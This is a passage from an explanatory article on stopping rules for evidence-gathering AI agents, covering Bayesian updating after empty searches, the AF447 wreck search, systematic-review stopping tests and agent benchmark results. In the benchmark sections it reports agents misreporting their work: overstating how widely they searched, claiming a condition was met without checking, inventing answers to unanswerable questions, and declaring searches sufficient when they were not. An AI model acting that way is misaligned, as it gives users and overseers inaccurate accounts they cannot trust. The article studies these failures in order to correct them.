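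*p*′ = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose an agent is looking for a fire service report on the depot and gives it a 0.30 probability of existing. The effect of empty searches depends heavily on *d*:

| Independent empty searches | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.6 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.146 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.027 | 0.0004 |

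If the agent reports a claim as refuted when its probability is 0.05 or below, the threshold used for the depot strike, it needs three empty searches that each have a detection probability of 0.6, or one with a detection probability of 0.9.

The table assumes that the searches fail for unrelated reasons. Rewording a query and sending it to the same index often breaks this assumption. Suppose the index contains 60% of such reports, and any sensible query would find a report if it were there. A second query then can't find anything the first one missed, so the probability stays at 0.146 however often the agent rewords the query.

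In a milder case, the index contains 75% of reports and each query finds 80% of those, which again makes *d* 0.6 for the first search. A second query lowers the probability to 0.107, but more queries can't lower it below about 0.097. To lower it further, the agent has to search another source, such as the fire service's own archive.

### The search for Air France flight 447

Search teams at sea have long used this arithmetic. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board, and by mid-2010 four searches had failed to find the wreck. French accident investigators then asked a team of analysts to map where it was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team did it.

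The wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. The team represented the wreck's possible locations with 75,000 points, based partly on earlier crashes and on how the bodies had drifted. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of each point by 1 − *d*, where *d* was the chance that the search would have found a wreck there. They then rescaled the weights to add up to 1, so a search that found nothing in one area made the other areas more likely.

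| Failed search | Detection probability where the team searched |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for debris, June 2009 | At most 0.30 |
| Ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons, June and July 2009 | 0.77 |
| Sonar, August 2009 | 0.90 |
| Sonar, April and May 2010 | 0.90 |

The first figure is low because the analysts found it hard to believe that an effective search would have missed all debris for almost six days. They therefore allowed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

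The team capped the sensors' probability of detecting a beacon at 0.9, because manufacturers and operators had been too optimistic in the past. It gave each of the two beacons an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.72. The team considered the second case more likely and gave it three times the weight of the first, which made the combined chance 0.77.

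Suppose a patch of sea has a 10% probability of containing the beacons, and a search would have a 77% chance of detecting them there. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2.5%. If both beacons were broken, the search provides no evidence and the probability should stay at 10%. The analysts doubted whether the beacons had worked, so they drew a second map that assumed both were broken.

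Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after one week. It lay in an area where the ships had already listened for the beacons, and the second map gave that area a high probability. Investigators later tested a recovered beacon with a charged battery, and it produced no signal. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area.

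This is a single success, described by the people who drew the maps. They also say they should have calculated the probability of beacon failure together with the location, instead of drawing two separate maps.

An agent dating the depot video has a similar problem when it looks for earlier copies. Suppose it gives "older footage" a probability of 0.30, and its search would find 60% of publicly posted earlier copies. If every older clip had been posted publicly, an empty search would lower the probability to 0.146. But if there is only a 50% chance that anyone posted the older clip publicly, *d* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the probability falls only to 0.23.

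Agents can measure part of *d* by running the same search on items they know exist. If the search finds 12 out of 20 known reports, 0.6 is a reasonable first estimate. It is probably a little high, because known reports tend to be easier to find.

### Estimating how much is still unfound

When an agent doesn't know how many things there are to find, such as independent sources on the strike, it can estimate how many it has missed from how often its searches return the same ones.

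The Good–Turing estimate is the simplest method:

chance that the next item is new ≈ items seen exactly once / total number of draws

Suppose an agent collects 50 posts about the strike and traces each to its origin. If ten origins appear exactly once, the chance that the next post has a new origin is about 10/50, or 20%. The agent nearly missed those ten, so it has probably missed others like them.

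*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that the estimate assumes each item is an independent random draw from the same source. The estimate is also unreliable for small samples. If an agent has seen only five posts, three from one origin and two from another, no origin appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which applies the method to a data-clustering algorithm, warns that a rule based on this estimate alone can stop too early for this reason.

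Another option is the rule of three. After *n* draws in a row with nothing new, an agent can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of future draws will be new. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses it to decide when to stop collecting example conversations for an AI agent. After 150 conversations without a new kind of decision, fewer than 2% of future conversations should contain one. The rule assumes that *n* was fixed in advance, so the 95% is only approximate if someone checks after every conversation. If the mix of tasks changes, the count has to start again.

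Web results fit these assumptions badly because search engines tend to rank popular pages first. Thirty results with nothing new may suggest that more results from the same query would add little, but they are almost no help in predicting what a search in another language would find.

Capture–recapture compares two searches instead. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first search finds *a* items, the second finds *b*, and *m* items appear in both, the estimated total is:

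*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose one search finds 20 relevant records and another finds 15, with ten in common. The second search found half of the first search's records, so its detection probability is about 0.5. Its 15 records should therefore be about half of the total, which puts the total at about 30. Together the two searches found 25 different records, so about five are missing.

Estimating the total from the overlap between two searches works if no records appear or disappear between the searches, the agent recognises duplicates, and records found by the first search are no more likely than others to turn up in the second. The last condition often fails online. Suppose there are 20 prominent records, which each search finds 80% of the time, and 40 obscure ones, which each search finds 10% of the time. On average, each search finds 20 records, and about 13 appear in both. The estimated total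 is about 30, half the true figure of 60. The agent would estimate that it had missed three or four records when it had missed about 33.

### Stopping criteria for literature screening

Researchers who write systematic reviews try to find every relevant study on a question, which can mean reading thousands of abstracts. Software can rank the abstracts by likely relevance, but the researchers still have to decide when to stop reading. They usually aim for a certain recall, the share of all relevant records that they find.

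*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) tested common stopping rules on data from completed reviews, with a target of finding 95% of the relevant records. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row missed the target in 39% of cases. Estimating the number of relevant records from an initial random sample did about as badly.

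Their alternative is a statistical test in which the reviewers stop following the ranking and read a random sample of the remaining records. They assume recall is still below the target and calculate how likely they would be to find so few relevant records in the sample. If the probability is below 5%, they stop screening. The calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws from a finite list without putting anything back.

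In one set of 5,999 records, 47 were relevant. When the reviewers had found 45 of them, recall was above 95%, but they could not have known that, because 5,029 records were still unread. To confirm it, they needed to rule out that three or more of those were relevant. If three were relevant and the reviewers read a random fraction *f* of the unread records, the chance of missing all three would be about (1 − *f*)³. This falls below 5% when *f* reaches about 63%, so they would have to read nearly 3,200 more records without finding a relevant one.

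In another set, about 690 draws that turned up no relevant records would be enough to rule out 13 or more relevant records among 3,369. Showing that almost nothing is missing takes much more reading when there were few relevant records to begin with.

The test missed the target in 3.3% of cases and saved 15% of the reading on average. A variant that treats the ranked records as if they were a random sample missed it in about 1% of cases and saved 17%. This variant relies on the ranking being at least as good as chance. Neither version formally corrects for repeated testing, although the low miss rates suggest the lack of correction did little harm.

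Later tests support the method. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, compared 15 stopping methods on 81 data sets. The hypergeometric test was the only one that never stopped before reaching its target. It was also cautious. After reaching a 95% target, reviewers read on average another 34% of the remaining records. Müller-Hansen, who co-wrote the paper, also co-invented the test, but the team has published its code and simulation data.

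Searches that stopped after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row found only 34% of the relevant ones on average. Repke and colleagues noticed that searches often turn up few or no relevant records for a while before reaching a new cluster of them. They suspect that the ranking software keeps favoring records similar to those already found. An agent that keeps searching for the same phrase could have the same problem.

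*When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,000 simulated screenings in which simple rules also proved unreliable, though it didn't test the hypergeometric method. On average, reviewers had to read 3% of one data set to find every relevant study and 77% of another, so no fixed percentage could work for both.

An agent can use the hypergeometric test on a closed body of records, such as 5,000 company emails, but not on the open web, which has no complete list to sample from.

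A search can sometimes support the right conclusion without finding nearly all the relevant studies. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) used reviews of medical tests to examine whether each test detects more than 75% of cases. One of its rules stops the search when the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases detected lies entirely above or below 75%. The rule reached the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time, after finding 42% of the relevant studies. It may work poorly when there are few studies, and it is open to optional stopping problems because it checks the interval after every study.

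This approach suits questions about an average, where one more study rarely changes the answer. But a single earlier copy of the depot video could prove the date wrong, so an agent can't stop just because everything it has found so far agrees.

### An agent that took an empty page as proof

*SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 103 research tasks written by experts. In one task, the agent had to find mutations in or near the gene RNLS that are linked to amyloid (protein deposits in the brain), then look up how common those mutations are among Amish people.

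The agent ran two similar keyword searches, both combining the gene's name with words for amyloid and genetic association. It stopped when the first page of results had no direct match, and reported that it could find no evidence of such a mutation in the scientific literature or in public databases.

The report made the search sound much wider than it was. Tang and colleagues suggest the agent could have looked up the trait in a catalogue of genetic studies and filtered the results by gene. General web searches often miss individual entries in such databases, so the search probably had a low chance of finding a relevant entry even if one existed.

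The agent should also have started with a high prior, since people rarely ask how common a mutation is unless they think it exists. If it had started at 0.90 and its two searches together had a 20% chance of finding the mutation if it existed, finding nothing would have lowered the probability only to 0.88.

One example can't show how often this happens, but Tang and colleagues say agents frequently treat the lack of an immediate match as proof that something doesn't exist. A harness can detect repeated queries, but forcing an agent to keep searching until it has an answer is also risky. In another SciExplore task, an agent had to find a paper with more than 50 references, and it claimed without checking that its candidate met this condition.

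### How to word a negative finding

Readers can judge a negative finding only if they know what the agent searched, how it searched, and what it could have missed. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends that literature reviewers who stop early report what recall they were aiming for and how confident they are that they reached it. Even if they stopped because they ran out of money, they should say so and estimate the risk of missing studies.

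*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 96 reviews that had used software to exclude records without a human reading them. In 57 of these, the reviewers did not say how they had decided when to stop.

For the depot video, "no earlier copy exists" claims far too much, and "no earlier copy found" tells the reader too little. A better version would be:

> I found no copy from before 3 May. I searched for four still frames in two reverse image search engines and checked the archives of six local channels from 1 April to 3 May. In a trial on 20 clips with known earlier copies, the same method found earlier copies of 12. It cannot find deleted posts, private messages or footage that nobody had posted before.

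## How AI agents decide to stop, and how to make them stop better

Few AI agents follow an explicit stopping rule such as Wald's. Usually the model decides when to stop, within a limit on the number of steps. In experiments, some agents answer before they have any good evidence, and others keep querying a source they have already recognised as useless.

### Answering without good evidence

Shao and colleagues, who count evidence as good only if it is both clear and sufficient, had a language model grade it in 28,493 runs on seven sets of factual questions. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, marked a search result as sufficient if the answer seemed to be there, and as clear if the result dealt with one subject rather than, say, two films with the same title. The agents were all versions of one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B:

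| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Original model with examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Four versions trained to search | 35.3% | 8.5% |

The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. It made the agents less hasty but somewhat more likely to hold back when they had what they needed.

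An appendix to the same paper says the trained agents answered before reaching good evidence 76.5% of the time, much more than the 35.3% reported earlier. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The rates for the four trained agents range from 22.6% to 46.1%, which is consistent with 35.3% but not 76.5%, so the lower figure is safer to quote.

The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered with none. Accuracy with good evidence may be this low partly because the grader compared each result with the agent's search query, not with the original question. A page that settled only one step of a two-step question could therefore count as sufficient.

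Newer models differ widely in when they stop. *AgentHop* (2026) asks agents to find papers by following citations. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 tended to stop too early, and had done so in 34% to 44% of their failures on questions with several target papers. Gemini 3 Flash and several Chinese models tended to stop too late. On questions with one target paper, they kept reading after finding it 61% to 89% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was the most balanced.

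The most recent results on stopping come from *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which agents could make up to 150 decisions per episode. Gemini 4 Argon chose to end 92% of its 900 episodes and used about 33 decisions on average. GPT-6 Astra chose to end 51% and used about 80. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose to end 43%, used about 112, and ran out of decisions in another 32%. Handling objects differs from gathering evidence, and these counts don't show which stops were right, but they suggest that developers should measure stopping again when they switch models.

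### Searching for answers that do not exist

An agent should stop early when a question has no answer that anyone could find. Xie and colleagues ran nine models with and without a search tool on roughly 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions the models declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. The models did worst on questions that left out necessary context, declining only 22% of them with search. One example is "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state.

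The web may be part of the cause, because people mostly write about what they know. Of the pages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% indicated that the question had no answer or rested on a mistake. The models declined to answer at least 89% of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated this, but at most 20% of the time when none of it did.

An agent investigating the depot strike has the same problem. There may be no public evidence of who fired the missile, but pages that name force X will be easier to find than a page explaining that nobody knows.

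Xie and colleagues also tried changing the prompt by telling the models that declining was acceptable, showing them examples, or having them first assess whether the question had an answer. Across six models, these changes raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined from 50% to between 60% and 63%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. The models still made up answers to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

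### When someone else ranks the results

An agent that stops after a few acceptable results relies on whoever put those results first. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in simulated online shops. In each task, exactly one product best met the user's request. One version of the shop showed the products without any steering, while the other used eight common sales tactics, such as sponsored slots, biased rankings and prices that don't include necessary extras until later. None of the product information was false, and the agent could find all of it before buying.

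Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without the tactics and 17.3% with them. In a separate test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Before the move, agents opened this product in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

The effect was strongest in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of runs without the tactics and in none of 50 runs with them. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's basic requirements. More reasoning had raised the same model's success rate from 51.7% to 90.0% in a smaller shop, but it did not protect the model when the best product was many pages away.

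Li and colleagues also noticed that agents often declared they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs. Such a statement is therefore poor evidence that a search was thorough.

Nobody has run this experiment on fact-checking, but search rankings also determine what an agent sees first. Reposts of the depot video from 50 accounts could fill the first page of results. An agent that stopped after reading three of them would miss the local channel that had posted the same clip on 1 May.

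### Agents that recognise useless results and keep searching

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found that agents recognised useless results but kept searching anyway. An inability to recognise useless results therefore mostly doesn't explain why agents search for too long.

The researchers gave seven agents two-step questions from HotpotQA, a data set based on Wikipedia. For each question, an agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. It could take eight actions, including giving its answer.

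The researchers then broke the search tool by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some runs, the tool never worked. In others, it recovered after one, two or three bad results, failed from the third result onwards, or worked throughout. An agent therefore could not do well by always giving up at once or by never giving up.

After each result, the team copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The original agent never saw the question, so the question could not affect what it did next.

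Every model whose judgements the team recorded labelled the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most models also identified 77% to 98% of the paragraphs that contained the necessary facts, so they were not simply labelling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B identified only 57%, and Search-R1, a model trained to search, labelled 89% of genuine results useless.

But the agents rarely acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. On the rest, they usually searched until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right from memory.

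The agents' expectations don't explain this either. The team asked the agents to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B estimated a higher chance for answering immediately at 595 points, but did so at only 32 of them.

### Working out what a stop responds to

It is easy to mistake a habit for a response to evidence. If a tool is broken from the start, an agent that always answers at its sixth action will do so after five useless results, and it will seem to have reacted to them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this mistake with a measure called the time-matched contrast, which compares decisions at the same step:

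contrast = P(answers, if every result so far was useless) − P(answers, if the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Both probabilities are based on the agent's own judgements of which results were useful. Suppose that after five results, an agent answers in 30 of the 100 runs where it judged no result useful, and in 10 of the 100 runs where it judged the second result useful but not the fifth. The contrast is then 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

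A positive contrast means a longer run of useless results makes the agent more likely to stop. An agent that stops at a fixed step or waits for its deadline should have a contrast of zero. A negative contrast means the agent is more likely to stop if it has found something useful, which can be reasonable but doesn't help it abandon a broken source.

The four open models in the study all had negative contrasts, from −0.11 to −0.02. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. It scored +0.12 on a similar measure based on when the tool broke. But it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where, in a separate run, it had judged five results in a row useless.

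### Telling an agent to stop and making it stop

Zhang and colleagues then tried several ways to improve the agents' stopping. Four of them only changed the prompt:

- **Permission:** the agent may answer from its own knowledge.
- **Budget:** permission, plus the number of actions left and a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong.
- **Price:** the budget prompt, plus a charge of 0.05 points per search, with one point for a correct answer.
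- **Stated rule:** permission, plus an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row.

In the last approach, the harness enforced the rule. It prompted the agent to judge each result and counted the useless ones in a row. After five, it removed every action except giving an answer.

The table gives the contrast across the four open models and the share of questions each one answered correctly, averaged over the six ways the tool could behave:

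| Condition | Contrast | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −0.11 to −0.02 | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Permission | −0.32 to 0.01 | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Budget | −0.20 to 0.00 | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Price | −0.19 to 0.09 | 32.6% | 31.7% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Stated rule | −0.31 to 0.09 | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
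| Enforced rule | 0.33 to 0.37 | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
| Budget and enforced rule | 0.19 to 0.27 | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

The rise in correct answers shows that the enforced rule is useful, but the contrast column doesn't, because the rule produces a positive contrast by design. Putting the same rule in the prompt had much less effect, and only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it. Losing count can't be the only reason, because when the researchers showed three of the models a running total of useless results, those models still didn't use it to decide when to stop.

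Judging by correct answers alone, a budget prompt seems about as good as an enforced rule. The difference appeared when the researchers doubled the budget from 8 actions to 16. With only the budget prompt, the three smaller models now typically gave their answer at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made roughly twice as many calls to the broken tool and got no more questions right. With the enforced rule, the typical stopping point stayed where it was, at the sixth action for two of the models. (Qwen2.5-7B usually answered at its second action, before the rule could apply.)

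Letting a model reason at length caused the opposite problem of giving up on the tool too soon. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool was permanently broken. But when the tool would have recovered after two bad results, the model still answered before seeing any genuine result on 47% of questions.

The enforced rule resembles Wald's test. Suppose a working tool returns something useless half the time and a broken tool always does. Five useless results in a row give a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5⁵, or 32, in favour of the tool being broken. If the agent initially put the chance of a broken tool at 10%, it should now put it at 78%. A useful result means the tool is working, so the count starts again. This calculation assumes the five queries are independent tests of the tool.

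Five bad results is not the right limit for every tool. The researchers chose it using practice questions, and their broken tools either recovered within three results or stayed broken. When they tried a tool that recovered only after five bad results, the rule made the agent give up just too soon, and the two Qwen3 models did 21 and 14 percentage points worse with the rule than without it. The bad results were also unusually easy to spot, since they had nothing to do with the question. When results were on topic but lacked the necessary facts, the models recognised 76% to 97% of them as useless but still seldom stopped.

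Forcing an answer suits trivia questions, which a model can often answer from memory. It would work badly for dating the depot video, because the model can't recall an event it has never read about. A fact-checking harness should make the agent leave the broken source, try another, and report the link as unresolved if nothing else works.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this by giving agents a working backup tool. By the fourth action, Qwen3-32B had switched to it on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17%. Having the harness disable the failing tool is safer than relying on the agent to switch. The harness may not need to ask the agent for extra judgements, because for three of the four open models, software that extracted the judgement from the agent's written reasoning worked about as well.

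### Detecting a search that has stalled

A harness can also look for signs that a search has stalled without asking the model anything. Kausik and colleagues built an "exhaustion gate" that measures, after every round, how similar the latest query is to recent ones and what share of the retrieved passages is new to the agent. If the queries stay similar and few of the passages are new for several rounds, the harness ends the search and makes the agent answer.

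The gate can measure how similar two queries are by dividing the number of words they share by the total number of different words in them. "Depot strike video 3 May" and "video depot strike May" share four of five different words, so their similarity is 0.8.

The team compared this gate with two that asked a language model whether the search had stalled. All three ran on the same agent, which had to answer questions about software code:

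| Gate | Change in accuracy | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Measures queries and passages | +16.2 points | −39% |
| Model, told to be cautious about stopping | −3.3 points | +159% |
| Model, given neutral instructions | −5.0 points | −56% |

The cautious model kept the search going far too long, and the neutral one ended it too soon. This was the most favourable case for the simple gate. Across three kinds of agent, the gate raised average accuracy by 6.9 points on the code questions, 2.8 on multi-step questions and 1.1 on questions about long conversations.

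The gate works best with the record of confirmed facts and open questions that the harness keeps for the agent, because the agent needs its earlier findings to answer when the gate closes. When the researchers erased the agents' memory after every round, adding the gate lowered accuracy on multi-step questions by 2.9 points. Giving the agents a short record often worked better than giving them the full history. On the same questions, one agent scored 14.4% with its full history, 9.0% with no memory, and 25.9% with a freely written record. A record in a rigid format was usually worse, partly because the model filled it with entries such as "no evidence".

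All of these results come from one old model, GPT-4o-mini. A more basic limit is that the gate can end a search that repeats itself but can't prevent an agent from stopping too early. It could also miss a stalled search if the pages differ in wording. For example, ten articles that paraphrase one post about the depot would count as ten new passages. To catch this, the harness would have to count new original sources rather than new text.

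### Deciding in advance what counts as enough

An agent that stops too early needs a different remedy, such as a list of what it must find before it may finish. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Salesforce researchers built to write reports for sales teams. Before searching, the system outlines every question the report should answer, so that whatever is easiest to find doesn't determine what the report covers.

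A planner then turns the outline into research steps and gives each one to an agent. Before searching, the agent writes down what it needs to find to complete its step. For a customer's organisational structure, this might be the relevant teams, the main roles, who reports to whom and who makes decisions. The agent searches until it judges that it has met these criteria. Between rounds, the planner compares the results with the outline and adds steps where something is missing.

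The team tested the system on reports about ten customers, using public web searches. They scored coverage with a checklist of 124 questions and also measured the share of answers that were highly useful in practice:

| System | Coverage score | Highly useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| New system with GPT-4.1 | 3.99 | 71.9% |
| New system with GPT-5.1 | 3.70 | 64.6% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 3.53 | 59.7% |
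| Google's research agent | 3.51 | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with search | 3.13 | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 1.44 | 3.4% |

On a public benchmark of research reports, the lead was much smaller. The new system with GPT-5.1 scored 53.4, while the best rival scored 52.4 and GPT-5.1 with an ordinary search tool scored 51.5.

These comparisons involve the whole system, so they can't show how much the completion criteria contributed. The researchers' own tests, which removed parts of the system, indicate that both the criteria and the limits on what each agent sees helped. Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy, since a report could address all 124 questions and get many of them wrong.

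A fact-checker's criteria should cover the strength of the evidence as well as the topics. For the date of the depot video, "find information about the date" is too easy to satisfy. A better criterion would be to search two image search engines and the local channels for earlier copies, compare the shadows and weather in the video with those on 3 May, and continue until the date reaches the standard of proof or the planned searches run out. Without that second stopping condition, an agent could never honestly stop working on an unanswerable question.

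### Refusing an agent's decision to stop

An agent that writes its own criteria can still decide too easily that it has met them. Some systems therefore treat the agent's decision to stop as a request that can be refused. In *Harness-Search* (2026), a separate auditor tries to write the answer from the evidence collected so far. It considers whether anything is missing, whether the evidence supports the answer, and whether the pieces fit together. If the attempt fails, the auditor tells the agent what is missing and sends it back to search.

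The shopping study gives the best evidence that a check before stopping can work. Li and colleagues built a harness in which the agent wrote down the user's requirements before browsing and could not change them later. The agent could also call a verification tool before buying, which prompted it to explain from the evidence why it had searched enough and to check whether any missing fact could change its choice.

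The team tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the 88-page shop, with 15 runs for each version:

| Version | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 0% |
| Similar advice in the prompt | 13.3% |
| Written requirements only | 6.7% |
| Verification tool only | 66.7% |
| Both additions | 80.0% |

Agents took 1.9 times the original number of steps with the advice in the prompt and 2.3 times with the full harness, so extra effort alone can't explain the gain. Some agents searched more widely before calling the tool, apparently because they would have to justify stopping. With only 15 runs per version, the percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 13% and 80% is unlikely to be due to chance. The success rate of a weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose only from 0% to 4.2% on tasks in a smaller shop.

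An agent might skip an optional tool. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, take the decision to stop away from the agent. They argue that a prompt can't correct a premature stop, because it has no effect once the agent has finished. Their monitoring program starts the agent, waits until its result files are complete, and passes a summary to a language model, which judges whether the work meets the conditions set at the start. If it doesn't, the program sends the agent new instructions and reopens the run. The run ends only when the program records it as finished, regardless of what the agent has written in its report.

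They tried this on an agent improving a model of where wildfires burn. In one run, the program did not let the agent stop and made it try combinations of changes it had not yet explored. The agent found nothing better and kept the original model, so having to continue did not lead it to invent an improvement. In another run, the program did not let the agent stop because its gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

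The judge also overruled the agent's choice of result in one run. Two versions of the fire model had almost the same overall score, 0.6774 and 0.6767, but the higher-scoring one was much worse at predicting fires in northern forests, so the judge chose the other. A check on an agent's decision to stop should likewise cover each link separately, since an agent could have overwhelming evidence that the camera was at the depot and almost none for the date.

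This evidence is still thin. Srinivasan and Paragiri describe a few runs and say the clearest case is a single run. The judge was the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5, so the two could easily miss the same errors. An auditor that always asks for more evidence could also push an agent into answering an unanswerable question. The auditor needs to be able to accept "unresolved" as a finished answer, and when it rejects an answer, it needs to name a search that could still change the verdict.

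### Training on pairs that differ in one exchange

Developers can also try to train the model to stop at better times. The obvious method is to show it many examples of searches that ended at the right time, but if those searches tend to be long, the model may instead learn simply to stop when a search gets long. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) found this in models they had trained to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions.

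Their alternative uses pairs of nearly identical conversations. They looked for a point where one question and answer raised another model's chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. The conversation up to and including that exchange became an example of when to stop. To make an example of when to continue, they replaced only the last exchange with a less informative one, so that the chance fell below 30%. Both conversations have the same length, so the model can't use length to tell them apart. GPT-4o added a written explanation of the right decision to each example.

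For the depot video, the last search in one member of a pair might return a reliably dated copy from 1 May, which refutes the claimed date. The other member would be identical except that the last search returns an undated repost.

The small trained model, with three billion parameters, chose better stopping points than the untrained model or one trained on ordinary examples. It also beat a simple rule that always stopped after a fixed number of questions, matched to the model's average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training had not focused on, but the other two models did worse than the simple rule there. The method also worked on mathematics problems, where the model had to decide when to stop reasoning.

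The written explanations are harder to assess. The researchers tested whether models could tell 102 conversations with enough information from those without. The untrained model was right 56.7% of the time. Training on pairs without explanations raised this to 84.9%, but training with explanations raised it to only 66.3%. Liu and colleagues argue that explanations nevertheless help the model generalise, since a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of the model trained with explanations did better than one trained on that of the model trained without them. But they tested that classifier on only about 30 conversations.

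Training data is the larger obstacle for open-ended verification. To find the decisive exchange, the researchers needed to know the correct diagnosis and measure how often a model reached it at every point. A developer could do this with old claims that investigators have since settled, but those may be easier than the claims an agent will face.

### A test of what makes an agent stop

An evaluator can adapt these experiments to find out how a particular agent decides to stop. The evaluator needs claims with known answers and a saved copy of every search result, so that each run starts from the same material. The test then has five steps:

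1. **Run the agent normally** and note the step at which it stops.
2. **Break one source** by replacing its results with irrelevant ones. Vary when the failure begins and whether the source recovers.
3. **Record the agent's judgements** by asking a copy of the conversation, after each result, whether it was useful.
4. **Double the budget** and repeat the runs.
5. **Change the order of the results** without changing their content, for instance by moving the deciding page from the first page of results to the fifth.

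The evaluator can then calculate the time-matched contrast, leaving out the last permitted action, where every agent has to answer or fail. The pattern across the runs indicates what the stopping point follows:

| The stopping point follows | Time-matched contrast | With twice the budget |
|---|---|---|
| The run of useless results | Positive | Stays the same |
| A fixed number of steps | About zero | Stays the same |
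| The deadline | About zero | Moves later |
| The first useful-looking result | Negative | Stays the same |

Real agents can mix these patterns. Qwen3-32B with a budget prompt had a contrast of zero, and doubling its budget moved its typical answer by only one step. The test also needs a fair number of runs. With 100 decisions of each kind, the contrast of 0.20 in the earlier example has a margin of error of about 0.11.

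Reordering the search results checks for the weakness that Li and colleagues found. If moving the deciding page changes the verdict, the agent is stopping too early, and whoever controls the ranking can influence what it reports.

For a fact-checking agent, the evaluator should also read what the agent reports after a source breaks. Suppose the image search for earlier copies of the depot video breaks and returns only pictures of other places. Its detection probability is zero, so the result is no evidence about the video's date. The agent passes if it notices the failure, tries another source and, if that doesn't help, reports the date as unresolved. It fails if it reports that no earlier copy exists, even if it stopped at a sensible point.

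## Combining confidence across a chain of inference

Suppose an agent has kept searching until every link in the depot case meets the 0.95 standard of proof. It still can't report that the video shows a strike on the depot on 3 May by force X, because that conclusion requires all four links to hold.

### The chain rule

The probability that two statements are both true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given that the first is true. Repeating this step gives the chain rule. For four links, with a vertical bar meaning "given":

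P(all four hold) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) × P(L₄ | L₁, L₂, L₃)

| Link | Probability, given the links above it | Probability that all links so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| The footage is genuine | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| The camera was at the depot | 0.96 | 0.912 |
| The recording dates from 3 May | 0.95 | 0.866 |
| Only force X uses the weapon | 0.95 | 0.823 |

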